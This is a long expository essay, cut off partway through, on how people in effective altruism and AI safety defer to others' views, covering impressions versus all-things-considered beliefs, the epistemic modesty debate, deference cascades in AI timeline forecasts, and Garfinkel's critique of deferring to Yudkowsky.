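# Epistemic deference in effective altruism and AI safety: when to adopt other people's views

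## Impressions and all-things-considered beliefs

Effective altruism is a movement of donors, researchers and volunteers who try to find out how to help others the most with a given amount of money or time. It took shape around 2010, and the risks from advanced AI have since become one of its main concerns. Its members' public debates take place mostly on LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI that grew out of the group blog Overcoming Bias in 2009, and the EA Forum is the movement's own discussion board. People on both sites like to state their beliefs as credences, which are degrees of belief given as probabilities. Unlike vaguer statements, credences can be tested for calibration, which is how closely the probabilities someone states match how often the predicted things happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about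 seventy of them happen.

To defer is to change a belief or a decision because of what someone else believes or advises, without having checked their reasons. Nobody can avoid it. If you looked into whether bed nets prevent malaria, you would rely on trials that other people ran, and you would still be trusting others on matters you hadn't checked, such as whether the wiring in your building is safe. On most questions, someone else would judge better than you if they had your facts. People in effective altruism and AI safety disagree about how much to defer, to whom, and what to tell others about it afterwards.

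### Knowing better and having the say

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes epistemic deferring, where you adopt someone's view because you think they are better placed to know, from deferring to authority, where you go along with someone because they have the right to decide. Taking a friend's advice on where to get coffee in a town they know is epistemic deferring. If you put up a fire alarm because your boss tells you to, you are deferring to authority, and you can still think the alarm is pointless. Large projects depend on deference to authority. A team building a big piece of software will never agree on every design choice, so someone has to make the final decision.

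You can defer to the wrong person in either case, by misjudging who the expert is or by accepting an arrangement you would do better to leave. Often, though, the problem is communication. Even if Aditi would make a better decision than Sarah, Sarah can do worse by deferring to her if Sarah can't explain her situation well enough or if the right decision involves more detail than Aditi can convey. In the extreme case, Sarah reads an article by Aditi and defers to what she imagines Aditi would say. Cotton-Barratt thinks this is a bigger problem for questions of what to do than for questions of fact, because good decisions depend so much on particulars. Deferring can also slow learning, since people who act on their own models find out sooner where those models fail. People may also keep a belief after it stops being useful if they forget that they adopted it from someone else.

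Confusing the two kinds of deference also causes harm. An employee might adopt the boss's plan as a working assumption and, some months later, believe it is right. This is hard to notice because the boss often does know more. Junior people may also adopt a prominent person's opinion to belong, and prominent people tend to welcome agreement as a sign of good judgement. Cotton-Barratt recommends that leaders who need people to follow a plan openly ask for deference to their authority, though this conflicts with the values of a movement that celebrates acting on your own conscience. Otherwise, he argues, they will use social pressure towards shared beliefs to get the same result, which coordinates people less well and harms their thinking more.

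### Where the distinction came from

You need some record of your own view to notice when you have borrowed someone else's. Your independent impression is what you would believe if you ignored the mere fact that others hold their views, but still used any of their reasons that you know. Your all-things-considered belief also takes into account what others believe and how reliable they are. An economist's argument for free trade changes your impression if it persuades you, whereas learning only that most economists favour free trade changes just your all-things-considered belief.

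The philosopher Zach Barnett, whose paper *Six Roles for Inclination* is about much the same state of mind under another name, gives two cases that show when an impression has changed. Ash solves a logic problem and sees that Violet, a better logician, has the opposite answer. In the first case, Ash checks her work, finds a slip, and derives Violet's answer herself. Her impression has changed, even though Violet's disagreement prompted her to check. In the second, Ash finds no slip, but decides purely because Violet disagrees that she must have misremembered what "tautology" means. Here her impression has not changed. The test is whether the other person's opinion is any part of the justification for the new view, not whether it caused you to look again.

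The idea came out of an argument about conformity. In *Conformity Questions* (2008), a post on Overcoming Bias, the software developer Hal Finney discussed the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which actors contradict what a subject can plainly see. Finney thought the subjects conformed too little, because when eight people tell you that your perceptions are wrong, they are usually right. Rolf Nelson replied in a comment that there was no accepted term for the opinion a person held before taking other people's opinions into account. Finney took this up in *Naming Beliefs* (2008), noting that people guess the number of beans in a jar less accurately when they call out their guesses in turn than when everyone writes a number down, because the later callers adjust their guesses to the earlier ones.

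According to *Independent impression*, the EA Forum's wiki entry on the term, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher who later founded LessWrong, proposed the name. Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk recommended the practice to LessWrong readers in 2009. The economist Robin Hanson liked the practice but found it hard to say whether something a person has just looked up in an encyclopedia, or vaguely remembers looking up years ago, is an impression or a belief.

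The idea was rarely used until Katja Grace revived it in *Impression track records* (2017). In her example, a friend describes a new project that sounds hopeless to you, but several people who run similar projects are excited about it. Your impression is that it will fail, but once you take their views into account, you believe it will probably succeed. Grace suggested recording how accurate people's impressions turn out to be, because a record helps you judge how much weight to give a source, and it is easier to learn which sources are good than which mixtures of sources are. That autumn, Gregory Lewis made an equivalent distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

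In *Independent impressions*, Michael Aird (2021) says he tries to keep track of his impressions and all-things-considered beliefs separately, and to say which one he is giving. He also tries to feel comfortable stating an impression that differs from those of people with more expertise, but he bases decisions on his all-things-considered belief. For example, it seemed plausible to him that a permanent dystopia was more likely than human extinction and deserved more attention than it got, but few people who had thought hard about existential risks agreed. He therefore moved his all-things-considered belief part of the way towards theirs and used it to guide his career. He still reports his impression sometimes, because a community whose members report only adjusted views can end up too certain and too uniform.

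### What happens when you report the wrong one

To see the reason for Aird's labels, suppose you and three friends each estimate the chance that a bill will pass, and you trust each of them as much as yourself. Your impression is 10%, and theirs are 30%, 40% and 40%. If you give all four equal weight, your all-things-considered belief is (10 + 30 + 40 + 40) / 4 = 30%.

A fifth person, equally trustworthy and with an impression of 10%, asks the four of you for your impressions. If you answer 10%, she gets (10 + 10 + 30 + 40 + 40) / 5 = 26%. If you give your pooled figure of 30% and let her take it for your impression, she gets (10 + 30 + 30 + 40 + 40) / 5 = 30%. She is four points off because she counts your friends' opinions twice, once from them and once as part of your number, while your own doubt is mostly lost. When many people in a community do this, the error can grow much larger.

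In Barnett's medical example, two equally good doctors reach opposite diagnoses and then compare notes. One stubbornly keeps her diagnosis, while the other humbly suspends judgement. A patient who considers only the doctors' final beliefs will lean towards the stubborn doctor's diagnosis, even though the evidence favours neither. So if the patient plans to weigh the two opinions equally, it is better for a second doctor to report an independent assessment.

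Taking a plain average is a rough rule, and Finney gave an example where it fails. Two coins land out of sight. You learn that one is heads, another person learns that the other is heads, and each of you truthfully puts the chance of two heads at 1/2. The average is also 1/2, but once you hear each other's estimates, you can both work out that the chance is 1, because anyone who had learned that a coin was tails would have said 0.

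People may not be able to keep their impressions separate from other people's views. Commenters on Aird's post expected the two kinds of belief to influence each other over time, and a reader of Grace's pointed out that any estimate already contains a great deal picked up from other people on related questions, as in Hanson's encyclopedia example. There is no sharp line between the two, but pooling mostly requires leaving out the opinions your listener will count separately, which people can usually do.

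### How far to move

In the example, you gave your own 10% no more weight than each friend's figure. Epistemic modesty is the view that you should do this in general, giving your own judgement no more weight than that of anyone equally reliable. Lewis defended a strong form of it in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). Yudkowsky attacked modesty at about the same time in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*.

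Lewis argues from symmetry that two equally reliable people who disagree should split the difference. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their evidence, yet Adam is 80% sure that a certain tree is an oak and Beatrice only 40%. An outsider who knows nothing about trees should say 60%, and over ten thousand such trees the outsider would do better by splitting the difference than by always siding with one of them. Adam knows everything the outsider knows, and being Adam rather than Beatrice gives him no reason to favour his own estimate. If he stays nearer to 80% because the leaves look so oak-like to him, he counts the leaves twice, since they already went into his 80%.

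The case for deferring is stronger when there are many people to defer to. If their errors are independent and scatter around the truth, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so the average of ten guesses is off by about a third as much as a single guess. Where experts know far more than you, Lewis compares your brain to a sundial and theirs to an atomic clock. Once you have read the clock, the sundial adds nothing. In *Gregory Lewis and Oliver Habryka trusting experts*, a debate with Habryka, of LessWrong, he said that your own impression of the balance of reasons counts for "virtually nothing" in most cases.

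Yudkowsky thinks the right amount of deference depends on what you are deferring to. In *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the book's opening chapter, he defers entirely to the market on the short-term prices of large companies' shares. Firms pay brilliant people to find errors in those prices, and whoever finds one profits by correcting it. The Bank of Japan's governors, by contrast, earned no bonus when the economy grew, and no outsider could make money by fixing their policy, so a mistake could last. Yudkowsky had written that the bank was creating far too little money, and a friend asked how he could possibly know. Less than a month later the bank changed its policy under a new governor, and real output, which had been falling, grew by 2.3%. Yudkowsky is arguing against more than Lewis's position, as a LessWrong commenter cautioned.

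That story is weaker evidence than it might seem. Yudkowsky himself calls it cherry-picked and grants that Nobel laureates had made the same criticism. He also relied on economics bloggers, whom he decided to trust over the bank after seeing their earlier predictions come true. Someone following Lewis's advice might have reached the same conclusion by asking which economists were the relevant experts.

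Yudkowsky argues more generally that modest reasoners ignore evidence. They ask how often people who think they reason well turn out to be right, and apply that average to themselves. But they also know much more about themselves, including what they have studied, which mistakes they have trained themselves out of and how their past judgements fared. Under probability theory, they should use all of this evidence. Yudkowsky says that, by the modest rule, a superintelligent machine should conclude that it is a psychiatric patient, because the minds that have so far believed themselves far cleverer than any human were psychiatric patients.

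Lewis has a good answer, which is to ask how you are better than the experts. Most cranks also have a story about why the experts are wrong. Showing that economists are biased helps you only if you are less biased by enough to make up for what they know and you don't. Lewis looked at people with a reputation for being right against the consensus, and he thought they did better than chance but were still wrong more often than right.

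Yudkowsky's best reply is about how advocates of modesty choose their experts. If every mind counts equally, he says, you should believe in God about as firmly as the average human does. Lewis instead puts theism at roughly 10%, because believers mostly did not reach their view independently and because better-informed people lean towards atheism. These adjustments are sensible, but they rest on Lewis's own judgment, and he admits that weighing opinions this way can come close to judging the question itself. He gives an example that is awkward for his own position. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would have dismissed the idea of a bomb many orders of magnitude stronger, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project were building one. Anyone who wanted to defer to the experts would first have had to decide which group that was.

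The two men are therefore closer than their slogans suggest, since Yudkowsky also defers, though to particular people. He once spent two months writing a script for teaching people to ignore sunk costs, against the advice of his colleague Anna Salamon, who wanted to improvise a session and see what happened. The script failed, and he became slow to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons. Relying on credentials would have misled him, since outsiders would have rated him the better teacher. Lewis's symmetry argument is hard to fault when you can tell who your equals are and they have thought independently. It gives much less guidance when you can't tell, as is the case for many questions in a young field. Each side also asks the other for a record of success, but neither offers more than anecdotes. Yudkowsky's own forecasts later became a separate subject of dispute.

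### What a view is good for once you doubt it

Lewis himself acknowledges that if everyone practised strong modesty and only worked out whom to believe, nobody would discover anything. His solution is to develop and defend your own view while conceding that the consensus is probably right. Barnett's paper in effect offers a philosophical defence of doing this sincerely.

Ash and Violet now belong to a team of five. Each player solves a problem and votes for one of two answers, and the team scores if the majority is right. Ash gets one answer, then sees the other on Violet's sheet. She should think Violet is probably right, but Barnett argues that she can still have good reason to vote for her own answer. Her vote matters only if the other four split evenly, in which case three players, including Ash, reached her answer and two reached Violet's. Suppose Violet is right 90% of the time and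 the others 75%, with independent errors. The team is then right about 93% of the time if everyone votes for their own answer, but only 90% of the time if everyone copies Violet.

With exactly those figures, Ash can copy Violet without making the team less accurate, if she is the only one who does. If a second person also copies Violet, the team does worse, because Violet's answer then gets three of the five votes. Ash should copy Violet if Violet is right 99% of the time and Ash only 60%. Barnett says the same applies if Violet errs only on problems that Ash couldn't solve either.

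Philosophers already work somewhat like this team. Barnett has often thought about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two from someone who has already predicted your choice. One-boxing seems right to him and he can defend it best, but so many people he respects are two-boxers that he would probably bet on two-boxing. He still counts as a one-boxer. It would be odd to defend a philosophical position by citing how many philosophers hold it. Barnett's explanation is that a philosophical argument aims to change the reader's impression, which a headcount cannot do.

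The distinction between impressions and all-things-considered beliefs bears on a standard objection to modesty, that most experts on disagreement reject its strong form, so a modest person should too. Lewis answers by exempting modesty from its own rule, which he admits is inelegant. Barnett, who defends the milder view that a trustworthy person's disagreement is some evidence against you, replies that the objection itself only appeals to how many experts disagree. It may well show that his side should be less confident, without giving them any reason to think their arguments are worse.

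Impressions also reflect how well a person understands a question. Barnett believes economists who say that a country can benefit from running large trade deficits, but whenever he thinks it through himself, he reaches the opposite conclusion. He presumably has the right answer without understanding why it is right. He uses this point against the philosopher Michael Huemer, who argued in 2005 that critical thinking is irresponsible because people who trust experts are right more often. Barnett replies that schools could teach students to form their own view of the evidence and also to base their final opinions mostly on what experts think.

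### The cost of having a view on everything

All this takes time, and commenters on Aird's post discussed how much time it is worth. One commenter, xccf, wanted people to choose their research and careers based on their own impressions. xccf argued that the community's work would then be spread in proportion to what its members independently thought, instead of concentrating on the most popular guess. People also understand their own reasons better than borrowed ones, xccf argued, and those who act on their own impressions are less likely to discover later that they misread someone they were following.

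Aird accepted the point about understanding but not the general policy. He wrote that it would be "very inefficient" to acquire well-informed impressions on every topic that bears on a career choice. He thought some people should study how American politics works while others compare causes, and that the case for dividing the labour gets stronger as the community grows. People's skills also differ, so if Alice and Bob disagree about which problem matters most, but each is better suited to the other's problem, both may do well to swap. Aird did not want readers to conclude that they should follow the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours without question, and he agreed that, other things equal, people do better on work whose case they understand. Michael Plant, another commenter, reserved deference for decisions where you lack the time or ability to find out why you disagree. For example,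 if a doctor told him to take something for a minor ailment, he would not try to check the reasoning.

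## How copied opinions distort beliefs about AI timelines

AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach some very high level of capability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. Many people need a timeline to make plans. If you expect AGI in three years, for example, you may drop a research project that would take ten. But few people have time to work out their own timeline, so they adopt other people's estimates, often from people who did the same. In this process, called a deference cascade, a few sources end up looking like many.

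### Ten reports from two sources

Suppose you put the chance of short timelines, say AGI within ten years, at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Then ten people tell you that timelines are short, and each is twice as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. If the ten reached their views independently, each report doubles the odds, so together they multiply the odds by 1,024. The odds are then 256 to 1, or a probability of about 99.6%.

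Now suppose that five of them got the view from Alice and five from Bob, and would have repeated whatever they heard, so you have in effect heard from two people. If Alice and Bob are each as reliable as a single reporter was before, the odds double only twice, to 4 to 4, which is 50%. The ten conversations could be word for word the same in both cases, so to know whether to be nearly certain or undecided, you need to know where each person got the view, which people seldom mention.

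Most real cases fall in between. Someone who checks part of Alice's reasoning before repeating her view adds some evidence, and so does someone who is good at judging forecasters and chose Alice over her critics.

### How careful people can still go wrong

A crowd can go wrong even if nobody in it double counts evidence or makes any other mistake. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how in 1992. In a simple version of their model, people take turns choosing between two answers, such as "short" and "long". Each has a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They can see what everyone before them chose, but not the evidence those people had. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

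The first person goes with her own evidence. The second gives the same answer if his evidence supports it and tosses a coin if it doesn't. Suppose both say "short", and the third person's evidence points to "long". The first person's answer cancels out the third person's evidence. The second person's answer is weaker evidence, because it may have come from a coin toss, but it still favours "short", so the third person says "short" too. The fourth person can work out that she would have said this whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position as she was. From then on everyone says "short", and their answers reveal no new evidence.

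The first two people both choose the right answer with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595, and both choose the wrong one with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. Otherwise they split, their evidence cancels, and the next two start over. The line therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%. However long it gets, the line does little better than a person acting alone, who is wrong 30% of the time. If 21 people instead wrote down the answer their own evidence favored and took a majority vote, they would be wrong about 3% of the time.

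People in the line can at least tell how little evidence the earlier choices provide. Someone who sees twenty identical choices should be about 75% confident that the choice is right before looking at her own evidence, because only the first two carried any information. If she treated all twenty as independent judgements, she would put the odds at more than 20 million to 1.

Forum discussion differs from this model in some ways that make cascades less likely. People there often state credences, which reveal more than a bare choice. The third person in the example would be 57% confident in "short" if her evidence pointed the other way and 88% if it agreed, so readers could infer her evidence from her number and the cascade would never start. A cascade can still start when people say only that they have "short timelines", or repeat a figure they have heard. Forum users also give reasons, argue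 back and change their minds as new evidence comes in. But they don't speak in a known order, so a reader usually can't tell who spoke first and whose opinion to ignore.

### Clarke's ten people

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, the researcher Sam Clarke (2022) suspected that people on the forums were treating copied timelines as independent ones. He guessed that few of the people who stated a timeline had formed their own impression, and that everything the community knew on the subject might come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". He worried that people would become too sure of their timelines and think the community had more or less settled the question. Circles of friends might also converge on a date for no good reason, although he saw some use in different groups planning for different dates. And if people don't discuss how they choose whom to trust,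 they never have to check whether their method makes sense.

One commenter came across such a chain in 2018. More than a dozen people said that AI was about to pass a certain threshold, and when the commenter asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them. A couple of those people in turn cited other smart people and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but because the dozen people were repeating what others had told them, their agreement was little more evidence than a single report.

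Another commenter doubted that giving reasons solves the problem. If someone you admire tells you that AGI is near and explains the technical case, you may think the case persuaded you when you are mostly trusting the person. You also hear only some of the arguments, and the speaker may have left out the counterarguments. Clarke replied that being persuaded by an argument doesn't count as deference, but people can't always tell whether they were persuaded or deferred. A third commenter added that people in a community can also copy each other's dismissals. If nobody in AI safety takes the AI critic Gary Marcus seriously, his claim that current methods can't lead to AGI may even make people more confident that those methods will.

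Clarke also ran a survey that month, which 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered. It asked whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines, and they could name themselves if they relied on their own impression. Respondents named themselves and Ajeya Cotra each at least twice as often as anyone else. Cotra had written a long report that forecast AI by comparing the computing power needed to train it with biological benchmarks such as the brain. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy. Weighting first choices more heavily than third choices barely changed the results. Clarke thought that Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano relied on similar assumptions and grouped them together, so a respondent who named all three had fewer than three independent sources.

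The answers were more varied than Clarke expected, and more respondents named themselves, perhaps partly because it is "cool to say you have inside views". Respondents gave less weight than he expected to the forecasting site Metaculus and to surveys of AI researchers. He was glad of both, since many researchers gave inconsistent answers in those surveys and forecasting isn't their job. He also concluded that someone who talked to lots of people could shift the community's beliefs more than he had thought.

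The survey can't show whether he was right about the ten people. Its respondents were volunteers who had seen a forum post, so we can't use it to estimate how common deference was in either community. They gave names but didn't say how much weight they gave each person. The survey also recorded only the people respondents deferred to directly, and Clarke suspected that some of the less popular names themselves deferred to the popular ones. People also don't always know where their views came from. One respondent later admitted to having probably claimed an independent view while relying on intuitions absorbed from other people. Cotra's forecast of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five or seven years had "trickled down" to this respondent, who would have given both less weight if they had been new.

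### Where those forecasters stand now

All this describes 2022, and the people at the top of the list have since changed their forecasts. Kokotajlo's have moved both earlier and later. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. His median, the date he thought AGI was as likely to arrive before as after, was 2027 when he began writing the scenario and 2028 by the time it came out in April 2025, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained.

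He has since forecast more specific milestones, such as when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. At the start of 2026 his median for this was late 2029. By April he had moved it to mid 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland had moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

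In November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call this report the biggest single reason for the latest change in their forecasts. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. The whole team, including Kokotajlo, now expects that in 2027 a company would choose AI researchers working alone over the best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down.

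Cotra also underestimated the speed of progress. In January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year the best AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In February, by METR's rough estimate, a new model already managed tasks of about 12 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had raised her guess to more than 100 hours. Her forecast covers software tasks and doesn't give a date for AGI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano went further in November and warned that AI could take over within six to twelve months.

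These three views in favor of short timelines aren't independent, though a newcomer could easily count them separately. Mowshowitz lists both Christiano's predictions and the AI Futures Project's update as reactions to the METR report, and by March Cotra was working at METR. People who respond to the same evidence aren't necessarily deferring to each other, but that evidence still counts only once. Here there is also some deference, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and everyone else has to take part of the estimate on trust.

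In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are changing their minds too quickly. He had largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier explainer, but he points out that they concern only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from AI that is superb at AI research to AI that beats experts in every field, because data from other fields may be slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence about that step. Someone who has copied only a date can't judge how much this objection matters to it, because they don't know which argument the date depends on.

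### What deferring to Yudkowsky may have cost

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, had made a similar point in September 2022. He wrote in *Dangers of deference* that a borrowed opinion comes without the details that produced it, so its holder can't use it well to guide action or revise it correctly when new information arrives. People who plan to defer also have less reason to look for new information. They may copy beliefs that nobody holds, by guessing a leader's views from the leader's public behavior. These problems get worse when people choose whom to follow by how many followers that person already has.

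Copied opinions can also distort what a group does. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argues that people working on AI risk put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build AGI, largely because many of them deferred to Yudkowsky. He calls this a correlated failure because many people made the same mistake by following the same person.

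He includes himself. When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, he would explain how it might help us control an AI's values. He wishes he had first said that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, and because it seemed interesting and he knew maths. His listeners could then have responded to it as one man's opinion rather than an apparent consensus.

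Benson-Tilsen's account is plausible but hard to test. He doesn't show that more persuasion would have worked, or that people would have turned to it if they had thought for themselves, since technically minded people may prefer technical work. Honest labels probably wouldn't have been enough either. People would have seen how much rested on one person, but someone would still have had to try something else. He also suggests that people should have been more open to approaches they weren't suited to or couldn't evaluate.

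He thinks the same thing is happening with timelines. Most of the money and effort spent on reducing AI risk assumes AGI within a decade, and he considers this consensus somewhat overconfident and less of a consensus than it appears. He would like people to admit when they believe in short timelines only because everyone else seems to, or because Alice and Bob do. He could then criticise Alice's argument instead of "taking potshots at an amorphous unaccountable ooze". The evidence of the following year mostly pointed to shorter timelines, which counts against the charge of overconfidence but has little bearing on how many people had their own reasons in 2025.

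Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written on LessWrong since its early days, objected that people need not have deferred to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had planned for a small team to win the race to build AGI safely, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to join the race. He had expected faster progress on hard problems such as decision theory, and he wrote so confidently that he encouraged people to defer. Dai said these mistakes were obvious at the time and that he had argued against them then. He added that anyone planning a career in AI risk could first have become an expert on its main strategic questions.

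Benson-Tilsen answered that each of those questions could take a career, and that he couldn't have mastered them when he was starting out. He had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. Since people will defer anyway, he wanted to make it less harmful. He had picked Yudkowsky as his example because deferring to him had turned out badly, even though Benson-Tilsen considers him the best strategic thinker in the field. Dai replied that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the strategic background but less good at choosing a strategy, and that readers could have learned from the explanations and then judged the strategy themselves. Dai accepted that he had partly misread the post. He also noted that Benson-Tilsen had written that people "don't have to stop deferring" to avoid the failure, which is odd advice if many of them should have stopped.

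Dai's argument is stronger for experienced researchers. His own objections from the time show that an outsider could spot the problems, and choosing a strategy was close to the centre of those researchers' work. Benson-Tilsen's answer holds up for a student deciding what to study, because students have to choose long before they become experts. Dai also asked why so few people noticed the mistakes. Benson-Tilsen called this a good question but off-topic, and said only that people naturally defer to stay in step with their group.

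### Saying whom you are following

Clarke's remedy was for people to say whom they defer to and how, instead of just giving a number such as "median 2040". Anyone who asks for a timeline should also ask where it came from. The answer might be that the person follows Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most, that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into her model without checking its assumptions, or that they have no view and don't know whom to trust.

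In *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), Benson-Tilsen adds several habits, including naming your sources. If the ten people in the first example had done so, you would have seen that their views came from Alice and Bob, and you would have stopped at 50%. Naming sources also helps people discard bad information, because a listener who knows that a study botched its analysis can ignore everyone who relies on it.

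He recommends that people who adjust their probability to account for other people's also give the unadjusted figure, much as Aird does with his impressions. If everyone in the 1992 model had reported what their own evidence pointed to, the group could have cut its error rate from 25% to 3% by majority vote. One EA Forum commenter follows a version of this rule, stating probabilities close to their own impression to avoid deference cascades.

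Benson-Tilsen also suggests sending critics to the person you rely on, say Carol. Many people in these communities feel that they should give up a claim if they can't defend it in debate, which pushes them to invent arguments for views they have borrowed. You could instead say that you trust Carol on this because she has answered her critics well so far, and that anyone who wants to change your mind should show that she is wrong. You can also say what would make you stop trusting her, such as a record of plausible arguments that later failed. A commenter worried that this would excuse people from giving their best arguments. Benson-Tilsen replied that they should give both the real cause of their belief and the best argument they know. The method puts a burden on Carol, who may not have asked anyone to defer to her.

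Forecasters themselves sometimes follow these rules. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast AI's boost to programmers was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the boost was doubling about every three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five months, explaining that he was "partly deferring" to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. Because he disclosed this, a reader who trusts all three knows not to count their estimates of that number as independent.

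Someone who decides to defer still has to choose whom to follow. In March 2026 an EA Forum user described having considered, half jokingly, assigning a different forecaster to each face of a die and planning a career around whichever one came up. The forecasters were all smarter and better informed than the user, who did not know how to choose between them. The user came to think that there is no neutral way to defer. Following superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, means deciding that a general record of calibration matters most. Following the heads of AI companies means valuing inside information more, and following LessWrong means trusting that community's way of reasoning.

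The choice of whom to defer to has made a difference. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic but came closest, even though they have an interest in promoting their products. Eighteen months is a short test, and another period could produce a different ranking. The EA Forum user had felt rigorous and humble while endlessly comparing forecasters, but doing so had also kept them from forming a view. They decided that deferring well takes serious thought about AI itself.

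## Ben Garfinkel's case against giving Yudkowsky extra weight

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, and that the most people could now hope for was to "die with dignity". He meant it, though some readers took the post for an April Fools' joke. By dignity he meant doing whatever most improved the odds of survival, however poor, so he wasn't telling anyone to give up, though the title suggested it.

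Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had done more than anyone else to develop and spread the worry about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Yudkowsky had also founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ben Garfinkel, who had worked on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, thought that many people, especially newcomers, were frightened mainly because Yudkowsky was. He replied in June 2022 with *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*.

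Garfinkel argues that when people estimate the risk from AI, they should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to any other intelligent person who has studied the subject at great length. He had earlier set a lower bar, of "a reasonable amount of time" spent on the subject. He still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, and noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference and often warns against it. Garfinkel himself estimated a low-to-mid single-digit percentage chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century, which he called extremely high. But someone who believes the chance is 99% may neglect every other danger, live in dread and put off people who would have listened to a calmer case.

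Garfinkel's evidence was a list of six examples, which he called cherry-picked. He wrote that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better, and that he hadn't properly read some of the works he cited. He gave himself about a 50% chance of later wanting to correct something. He thought a one-sided list was fair because many readers already admired Yudkowsky, who often drew attention to his own successes.

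### Nanotechnology and the first plans for AGI

The first example is an essay that Yudkowsky last updated in 1999, when he was about twenty. He expected molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, "no later than 2010". He thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain and could destroy the planet, so he wanted superintelligent AI to arrive first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first tried to build AGI itself.

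The second example is that plan. In 2001 the institute's best guess was that its AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It was also designing a programming language, Flare, which it expected to solve problems that no other language realistically could. In a notice to would-be programmers, which Garfinkel dates to about 2005, Yudkowsky still thought a very small, brilliant team could build AGI using his theory. Garfinkel knew of no promising later work that built on any of this.

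Oliver Habryka compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's school essays. At school, he had believed that any given nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The 2001 forecast also came with the caveat that it was "only a guess" and depended on funding. Habryka was confident he could write a more damaging list about any other central figure in effective altruism.

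Garfinkel answered that few people that age decide a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, found an organisation to prevent it, and spend years working on it. The prediction also closely resembles the one Yudkowsky makes about AI today. Habryka replied that he had spent much of his teens fighting the surveillance state, and that it might be reasonable to judge him the same way. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, thought better of a young person who acts on an unusual belief than of one who holds it and does nothing.

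One commenter argued that the failed prediction of doom shouldn't count against Yudkowsky at all, because if it had come true nobody would be here to give him credit. Another replied with a story in which terrorists have tied up you and your friend Eli. Eli is 99% sure that a device across the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding each minute. Twelve hours later nothing has happened, and Eli starts to suspect that the light fixture is a bomb. The second commenter argued that you should trust Eli less by then, even though you could never have lived to see him proved right. The first commenter mostly conceded.

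Youth is a fair excuse for the essay on nanotechnology, since Yudkowsky wrote most of it at seventeen, according to Bensinger. The date it predicted was also close to the one given by Eric Drexler, the leading authority on the subject. The plan to build AGI is harder to excuse, because Yudkowsky was in his mid-twenties when the notice to programmers appeared, and the disclaimer on his website doesn't cover that period. Bensinger said that if Yudkowsky had thought his very first idea was likely to work, that would be "a totally fair criticism".

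### The debate with Robin Hanson

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson on how advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement". A small team with a few deep insights would write a program that could improve its own code. Each improvement would make the program better at finding the next, and it would soon surpass everyone. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated the importance of computing power and of what Hanson called content, roughly data and accumulated knowledge.

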